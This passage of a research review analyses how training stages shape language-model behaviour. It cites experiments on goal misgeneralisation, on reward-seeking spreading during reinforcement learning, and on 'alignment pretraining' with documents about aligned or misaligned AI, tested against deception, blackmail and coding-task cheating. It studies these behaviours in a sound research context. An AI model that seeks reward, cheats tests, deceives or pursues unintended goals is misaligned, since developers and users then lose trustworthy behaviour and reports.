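For example, if the better policy's λ is higher by 98 and its regret is lower by 0.1, the switch comes after about 8,900 episodes. If the regret difference is 0.01, the switch comes after about 114,000. If training works in a similar way, performance should alternate between plateaus and sudden improvements, with λ rising at each improvement.

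Elliott and colleagues tested this with a simulated mouse looking for cheese on a grid of 11 by 11 cells. In the main setting, 40% of episodes put the cheese in the top-left corner and the rest put it anywhere at random. A convolutional network trained with REINFORCE went through three phases:

| Phase | What the mouse does | Average estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, ignoring the cheese | 28 |
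| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

The averages come from 25 runs. Regret fell sharply at each transition while λ rose, as the theory predicts. In some other settings training skipped the second phase, so the plateaus weren't inevitable. Late in the third phase, the estimate of λ drifted down although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. The weights were therefore still moving towards a simpler version of the same policy, a change that a forecaster watching only the policy would have missed.

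A run that stopped in the second phase would have produced a mouse that seems to seek the corner. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. Earlier work had shown that if the cheese is always in the corner during training, the mouse learns to go to the corner and keeps going there when the cheese is elsewhere. In that training, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earn the same reward in every episode, just as all three solutions did on x_1.

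If two solutions have equal regret, the first term of F cancels and only λ log n remains, so the theory predicts that the simpler one wins. More training of the same kind strengthens the preference, by a factor of n if the values of λ differ by 1. This suggests that extra training can't shift the preference to a helpful model if a pretender is simpler to represent. But using this result would require estimating λ for both kinds of model, and the experiments cover only a small grid world.

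The theory can also fail to distinguish between optimal weights. In the two-prompt example, these weights lie on a straight line and every point on it has the same λ, so the choice between them depends on the prior. In actual training it depends on the optimiser, and Elliott and colleagues leave open how their posterior relates to the weights that gradient training finds. Their main theorem also assumes that no episode can have a higher return than the optimal policy's average from the same starting point. That holds when the environment has no randomness, but it can fail when chance affects the return.

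This version of the theory doesn't handle several stages. The natural way to include an earlier stage would be through the prior, which represents knowledge from before the current data. But the prior adds only a constant to F, while the other terms grow with n, so the earlier stage's relative effect becomes negligible as data accumulates. Elliott and colleagues accept that the prior could matter a lot when n is small, but don't analyse that case. The posterior also has no KL penalty or reference model, so it can't be combined directly with the chaining rule.

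### Which traits spread during training

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that measures training pressures to help explain why particular traits become more common during reinforcement learning. They tested it on several training setups. They want to know which pressures spread misaligned traits, so that developers can remove the cause instead of training against the symptoms.

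The post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to predict when training should favour reward-seeking over habits that earn high reward without reasoning about reward. In the model, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when the starting probability of reward-seeking and the variety in training are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

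A calculation shows why variety could have this effect. In basic policy-gradient training, the number of updates a rare habit needs before it spreads is roughly inversely proportional to its starting probability. Suppose a trick that works in only one environment starts at 1%, reward-seeking, which works in all of them, starts at 0.001%, and both earn the same reward. If the developer divides training equally among K environments, each local trick is reinforced in only 1/K of the updates, while reward-seeking is reinforced in all of them. Reward-seeking therefore spreads first if K is more than 1,000.

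Under the reweighting formula, adding other environments can't change the optimum for a given one. But if the toy model is right, the mix of prompts affects what a model learns on each prompt. Developers can test this by varying the mix while keeping the rewards fixed.

Trait Selection Decomposition concerns changes during reinforcement learning, so it doesn't yet cover pipelines that also contain supervised stages. The pressures measured in one run are also specific to the model in that run. Forecasting a later stage from π_0 would first require predicting how common each trait will be when that stage begins.

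The research group Geodesic studies that starting point directly, using a toy model of how the checkpoint left by pretraining, midtraining and a first round of SFT affects a long reinforcement learning stage. One of its main ideas is that behaviours which are already common gain the most. Suppose midtraining reduces a harmful but rewarded habit from one response in 1,000 to one in 10,000. At the exact optimum, the habit's final odds are also ten times lower. In the simple policy-gradient calculation, the habit needs about ten times as many updates before it spreads, and the stage may end before that happens.

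## Stage order and the survival of early training in real pipelines

The chaining rule predicts that the order of stages doesn't matter and that the effects of early stages persist. Experiments on whole pipelines contradict both predictions. But most of those pipelines include supervised fine-tuning or distillation, to which the rule doesn't apply.

### Methods that copy a target

SFT trains a model to reproduce a dataset. With enough data and training, its optimum on the training prompts is the distribution the examples came from, whatever model the stage started with. On-policy distillation (OPD) also has a fixed target. A student writes responses, a stronger teacher scores every token, and training minimises KL(π‖π_T), where π is the student and π_T is the teacher. The KL reaches its minimum of zero when the student matches the teacher.

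That objective can be rewritten as a penalised stage with β = 1:

−KL(π ‖ π_T) = E_π[log(π_T/π_(k−1))] − KL(π ‖ π_(k−1))

The reward here is log(π_T/π_(k−1)), which depends on the model that enters the stage. This violates premise 3, that each reward is a fixed function the forecaster knows beforehand. A stage with a fixed reward adds a set amount to the log-odds of A over B, but a copying stage adds whatever amount is needed to match the teacher. If the teacher gives A nine times as often as B, a student ends at nine to one whether it starts at even odds or at one to nine.

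At its optimum, a copying stage therefore erases whatever earlier stages taught about the prompts it trains on, so it matters a great deal whether that stage comes first or last. An order effect that involves SFT or distillation means the chaining rule doesn't apply to that pipeline, but it doesn't refute the rule.

### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation

*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, by a team at Salesforce, mostly uses Qwen3-4B-Base as the student and Qwen3-14B as the teacher. All scores are average accuracy on six maths benchmarks and one science benchmark. The team found three ways an earlier stage changed what a later one achieved.

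One concerns how the student is prepared for distillation.

| Preparation of the student | Accuracy before OPD | Accuracy after OPD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 29.2% |
| 150 steps of SFT on the teacher's correct solutions | 33.4% | 35.3% |
| RLVR | 38.5% | 28.4% |

RLVR had raised the student's accuracy by almost 20 points, but after distillation the student scored no better than one that had skipped RLVR. This looks like the erasure we would expect when a later stage trains the student to copy a teacher. The benefit of SFT survived, probably because its examples came from the same teacher and so trained the student towards the same target.

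The student was still far from the optimum. The teacher scored 42.1%, and the RLVR-trained student scored below both the teacher and its own starting point, even as its KL divergence from the teacher kept shrinking. A forecast that it would score between the two would have been wrong.

The team also changed the teacher. RLVR raised the teacher's accuracy from 42% to about 57%, and the best accuracy its students reached during distillation rose from 33.6% to as much as 43.7%. Fine-tuning the teacher on its own correct solutions left its accuracy unchanged and barely helped the students. This result is less surprising under the theory, because a different teacher gives the distillation stage a different target.

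For the third effect, the team trained students with either SFT or OPD, then gave them all the same RLVR stage. The ranges cover checkpoints from different points in the SFT or OPD training.

| Student | Accuracy after SFT, then RLVR | Accuracy after OPD, then RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.4–36.8% | 38.5–43.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1–25.7% | 26.7–27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.7–19.6% | 20.1–21.5% |

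The 4B result is the most informative because the SFT checkpoints started RLVR slightly ahead on average, whereas in the two smaller models the OPD checkpoints already had a lead. Longer distillation also lowered the final score. The OPD checkpoint from step 50 led to the best result, while later checkpoints, whose accuracy had already dropped, finished at 38.5–40.8%.

RLVR's reward is fixed in advance, but the team ran it without a KL penalty, so premise 4 fails. Even with a penalty, the reweighting formula wouldn't predict that two models with equal accuracy end up equal, because the result depends on each model's whole distribution of responses, not just its accuracy.

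These experiments come close to a direct swap of two stages. RLVR followed by OPD gave 28.4%, and OPD followed by RLVR gave at least 38.5%. But both orders used the same set of maths problems for the first stage and a different set for the second, so swapping the methods also changed which problems each one trained on.

A small side experiment tested order more strictly by rearranging the same material. Qwen3-1.7B went through four rounds of SFT and OPD, each with a different checkpoint of the RLVR-trained teacher. When the checkpoints went from least to most trained, accuracy on four maths benchmarks improved across the rounds to 21.4%. The reverse order produced no lasting improvement. This is the expected result if the last target dominates, but each order had only one run, and many responses hit the length limit.

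### DPO and GRPO in both orders

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, come closer to meeting the conditions of the chaining rule. They used survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. They built eleven datasets from 25 rewordings of each training question, with one group's share of the answers ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%.

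They then trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters along five paths. Every path began with SFT, then either stopped or continued with DPO, GRPO, DPO followed by GRPO, or GRPO followed by DPO. Each DPO stage used β = 0.1 and its starting checkpoint as the reference, as the chaining rule requires. The GRPO stages had no KL penalty.

Liu and colleagues mainly measured the share of a model's answers that sided with one group, counting only answers that matched either group's majority. They call it amplification when this share is more lopsided than in the dataset. Amplification on the trained questions, averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups, was as follows.

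| Path | Amplification, percentage points |
|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 |

The highest possible average is 25. Part of the effect comes from counting only each model's top answer, because a model that perfectly reproduced a 60–40 split on every question would score 100–0. When Liu and colleagues compared full answer distributions, they still found amplification, but less of it, and amplification fell most for SFT.

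They conclude from the last two rows that the order of DPO and GRPO matters, but the comparison doesn't isolate order. Only the final stage used the lopsided dataset, and all earlier stages used a balanced one, so swapping the methods also changed which one learned from the lopsided data.

The paper also includes a cleaner swap, in which the final dataset is balanced too, so both three-stage paths use the same data throughout. For these runs it reports the models' confidence, which is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. The last column shows what each value would mean for a question with two options.

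| Path, all data balanced | Confidence | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | below 0.25 | 79–21 or closer |
| SFT, DPO | about 0.7 | 95–5 |
| SFT, GRPO | about 0.5 | 89–11 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | above 0.9 | 99–1 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | nearly 0.8 | 97–3 |

Stage order made a difference, but a modest one compared with the differences between models. After SFT and GRPO, for example, confidence was 0.26 in Qwen and nearly 1 in OLMo.

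The DPO row is a bigger problem for the theory. When people's preferences are evenly split, the exact optimum of a DPO stage is the reference model, so confidence should have stayed below 0.25. But each rewording carried only one label, so the DPO loss had no finite optimum. Premise 1 therefore fails even though the reference model and β met the rule's requirements.

For GRPO the missing penalty is enough to explain the failure, because with balanced data both groups' answers earn the same reward on average.

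None of these experiments swaps the order of two stages that each have a known reward and a KL penalty. The helpfulness and safety runs by Wachi and colleagues are the closest test of stage order, and the difference between them was small enough to be due to chance.

### Which early preferences survive

Liu and colleagues also tested persistence by using SFT to give eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B different political leanings, from 0% to 99% agreement with Democrats. They then looked for a final-stage dataset that would bring each copy back to an even balance.

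Another round of SFT worked for every copy, using a dataset that was between 40% and 60% Democratic. The starting point made little difference, as the theory predicts for a method that copies its training data.

With DPO, by contrast, training on balanced data left each copy close to its original leaning, and stronger leanings needed larger opposing majorities to remove them. The reweighting formula predicts this pattern. A DPO stage in which a share p of the labels favours an answer should add log(p/(1 − p))/β to that answer's log-odds. At β = 0.1, cancelling a 95–5 leaning takes 57% opposing labels, and cancelling a 99.9–0.1 leaning takes 67%.

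This is the best evidence in these studies that an earlier stage's contribution stays in the sum. It comes from a stage with a preference-based reward, a known β and the right reference model. It supports the predicted direction more than the predicted size, because the same formula was wrong about confidence.

For some copies, GRPO could not restore the balance with any dataset. Without a KL penalty, its optimum for any uneven dataset is to give the majority's answer every time, which would erase the earlier leaning completely. But GRPO learns only from reward differences among sampled answers, and here it drew eight per prompt. If the model gives the opposing answer 1% of the time, all eight samples agree in 92% of cases and provide no learning signal. Training therefore stalled, and this, rather than a persisting reward term, is why the early preference survived.

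Training paths with both DPO and GRPO preserved even more of the early leaning. For each model, the table gives the number of copies, out of eleven, that no final dataset could balance.

| Training after the initial SFT | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO, then GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| GRPO, then DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

Some of this persistence is unsurprising because the middle stage of the three-stage paths used the same lopsided data as the initial SFT, so the last stage had to undo two earlier stages. The effect of order also varied between models. It was large in OLMo and went in the opposite direction in Qwen.

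Early training can also persist without showing in a model's answers. Liu and colleagues took Llama models that leaned Democratic after three stages and fine-tuned them further on Republican answers. This flipped 28% of the Democratic answers in models that had leaned Democratic from the start, 41% in models that had started out neutral, and 83% in models that had started out Republican. The models had similar leanings before this fine-tuning, so those leanings alone would not have predicted how differently they responded to it.

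### Documents about aligned AI

For safety, it matters more whether an early stage can make a model behave better in a way that lasts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of the models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction, about AIs facing high-stakes choices. They tested the models on 4,174 scenarios involving such choices, each with an aligned and a misaligned option.

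On the questions that had inspired the documents, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. With documents about aligned AIs the rate was 9%, and with documents about misaligned AIs it was 51%. Documents about aligned AIs also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on textbook questions that had not inspired any documents.

All the models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model now chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, while the model trained on aligned documents did so 9% of the time.

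Under the chaining rule, identical later stages should leave the gap in log-odds between two models unchanged. Here the ordinary model's odds of misalignment were about 8 times the other model's before post-training and about 5 times afterwards. Most of the gap remained, though the comparison is rough because the rates are shares of questions and the prompts differed.

The result for the model trained on misaligned documents is harder to explain. That model started worse than the ordinary model and ended better, although both had the same post-training. A sum of fixed terms wouldn't normally reverse the models' order, but the rule doesn't apply to this pipeline because it includes SFT. The reversal may also be partly noise, since Tice and colleagues ran each condition only once.

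In March 2026, OpenAI tested the same idea on a pretrained model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents and another on 230,000 of their misaligned ones, and left a third copy unchanged. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on maths, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps, which shrank further on the textbook questions. On chat tests covering deception, blackmail and following OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents behaved similarly in all but two cases. In one of those, the copy trained on misaligned documents behaved better. On tests where the model acted as an agent, such as impossible coding tasks that test whether it cheats, the three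 copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

Both experiments found a lasting effect on the scenario questions, and only OpenAI tested chat and agentic tasks, so their results conflict less than they appear to from the headline findings. The experiments also differ in many ways at once.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | About the size of o4-mini, already pretrained |
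| Synthetic text | About 5.5 billion tokens, mixed into all pretraining | About 340 million tokens, in a separate stage |
| Later training | SFT and DPO, with some safety examples | SFT and RLVR, without safety examples |
| Reasoning before answering | No | Yes |

OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few. Tice and colleagues have some evidence against this. When they added 500 million tokens of aligned documents at the end of pretraining, the misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% for the version with over ten times as many. A larger model with more pretraining could still need more of these tokens. Tice and colleagues did not try RLVR, so running it on their models is the obvious way to separate the effect of reasoning training from other factors.

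In both cases, premise 5 fails first, because the later stages didn't train on scenarios like those in the tests. A forecaster who applied the rule anyway would expect the documents' effect to survive intact. But in OpenAI's runs, alignment scores rose during RLVR on every chat test except blackmail, although nothing in that training rewarded alignment. The change came through the shared weights, and on the chat and agentic tests it was larger than any difference between the two kinds of document.

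Both teams also found that training on misaligned documents could leave a model better behaved than training on none. They suggest that early exposure to misbehaviour in text makes it easier for later training to identify and discourage that behaviour. If so, the early stage matters partly because of what it lets the model learn next, which log-ratios don't measure.

### Predicting reinforcement learning from a fine-tuned checkpoint

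A more modest task is to forecast only the next stage, using measurements of the current checkpoint. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that scores well on maths after SFT will also score well after RLVR. Companies often assign the two stages to separate teams, and the SFT team typically passes on its highest-scoring model. Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models, using over a million GPU hours, and found that this model is often not the one that scores best after RLVR.

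Accuracy after SFT was most misleading about results after RLVR when developers repeated the same data many times. Eight passes through a dataset gave better scores after SFT than two, but worse results after RLVR. Training only on short solutions had a similar effect, because short solutions are easy to learn but prepare the model less well for RLVR. SFT raised Qwen3-4B's scores substantially, but after RLVR the model often did no better than it did without SFT, and sometimes did worse.

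Kang and colleagues found two better predictors: the model's loss on held-out SFT examples, which rises when the model overfits, and Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is correct. The table shows how much of the variation in final accuracy each measure predicted on models it had not been fitted to (R², where 1 is perfect).

| Measure after SFT | Llama 3 8B, varying amount of data and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B, same | Llama 3 8B, varying choice of data | Mistral NeMo 12B, same |
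|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Held-out loss | 0.88 | 0.79 | – | – |
| Pass@64 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Held-out loss isn't comparable across models trained on different datasets, because some datasets are harder to predict. The table also leaves out Qwen, whose final scores were too close together to rank usefully.

The reweighting formula explains why Pass@64 should predict accuracy after training. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 30% of the time. The first has higher accuracy, 50% against 30%. But with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000. That raises the second model to nearly 100% and leaves the first at 50%, because reweighting can't raise a probability of zero. Before training, Pass@64 is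 50% for the first model and almost 100% for the second, so it correctly ranks their accuracy after training.

This may also be why OPD checkpoints gained more from RLVR than SFT checkpoints with similar accuracy. The Salesforce team ruled out overall entropy as the explanation, since checkpoints with similar entropy still gained different amounts. Measuring Pass@64 on the same checkpoints would be an easy check.

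Kang and colleagues made their predictions by fitting a straight line to completed runs, not by using the formula. Premises 1, 4 and 5 all fail in their experiments, because they ran RLVR with no KL penalty, stopped after three passes through the data and tested on other problems. When they varied the choice of data for Llama, a line fitted to the Pass@64 of only three models predicted the other fourteen with an average R² of 0.89.

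That is useful to a developer who already has the fine-tuned checkpoints and can do a few trial runs. Someone forecasting from π_0 would first have to predict each checkpoint's Pass@64, and SFT has no stated reward to calculate it from.
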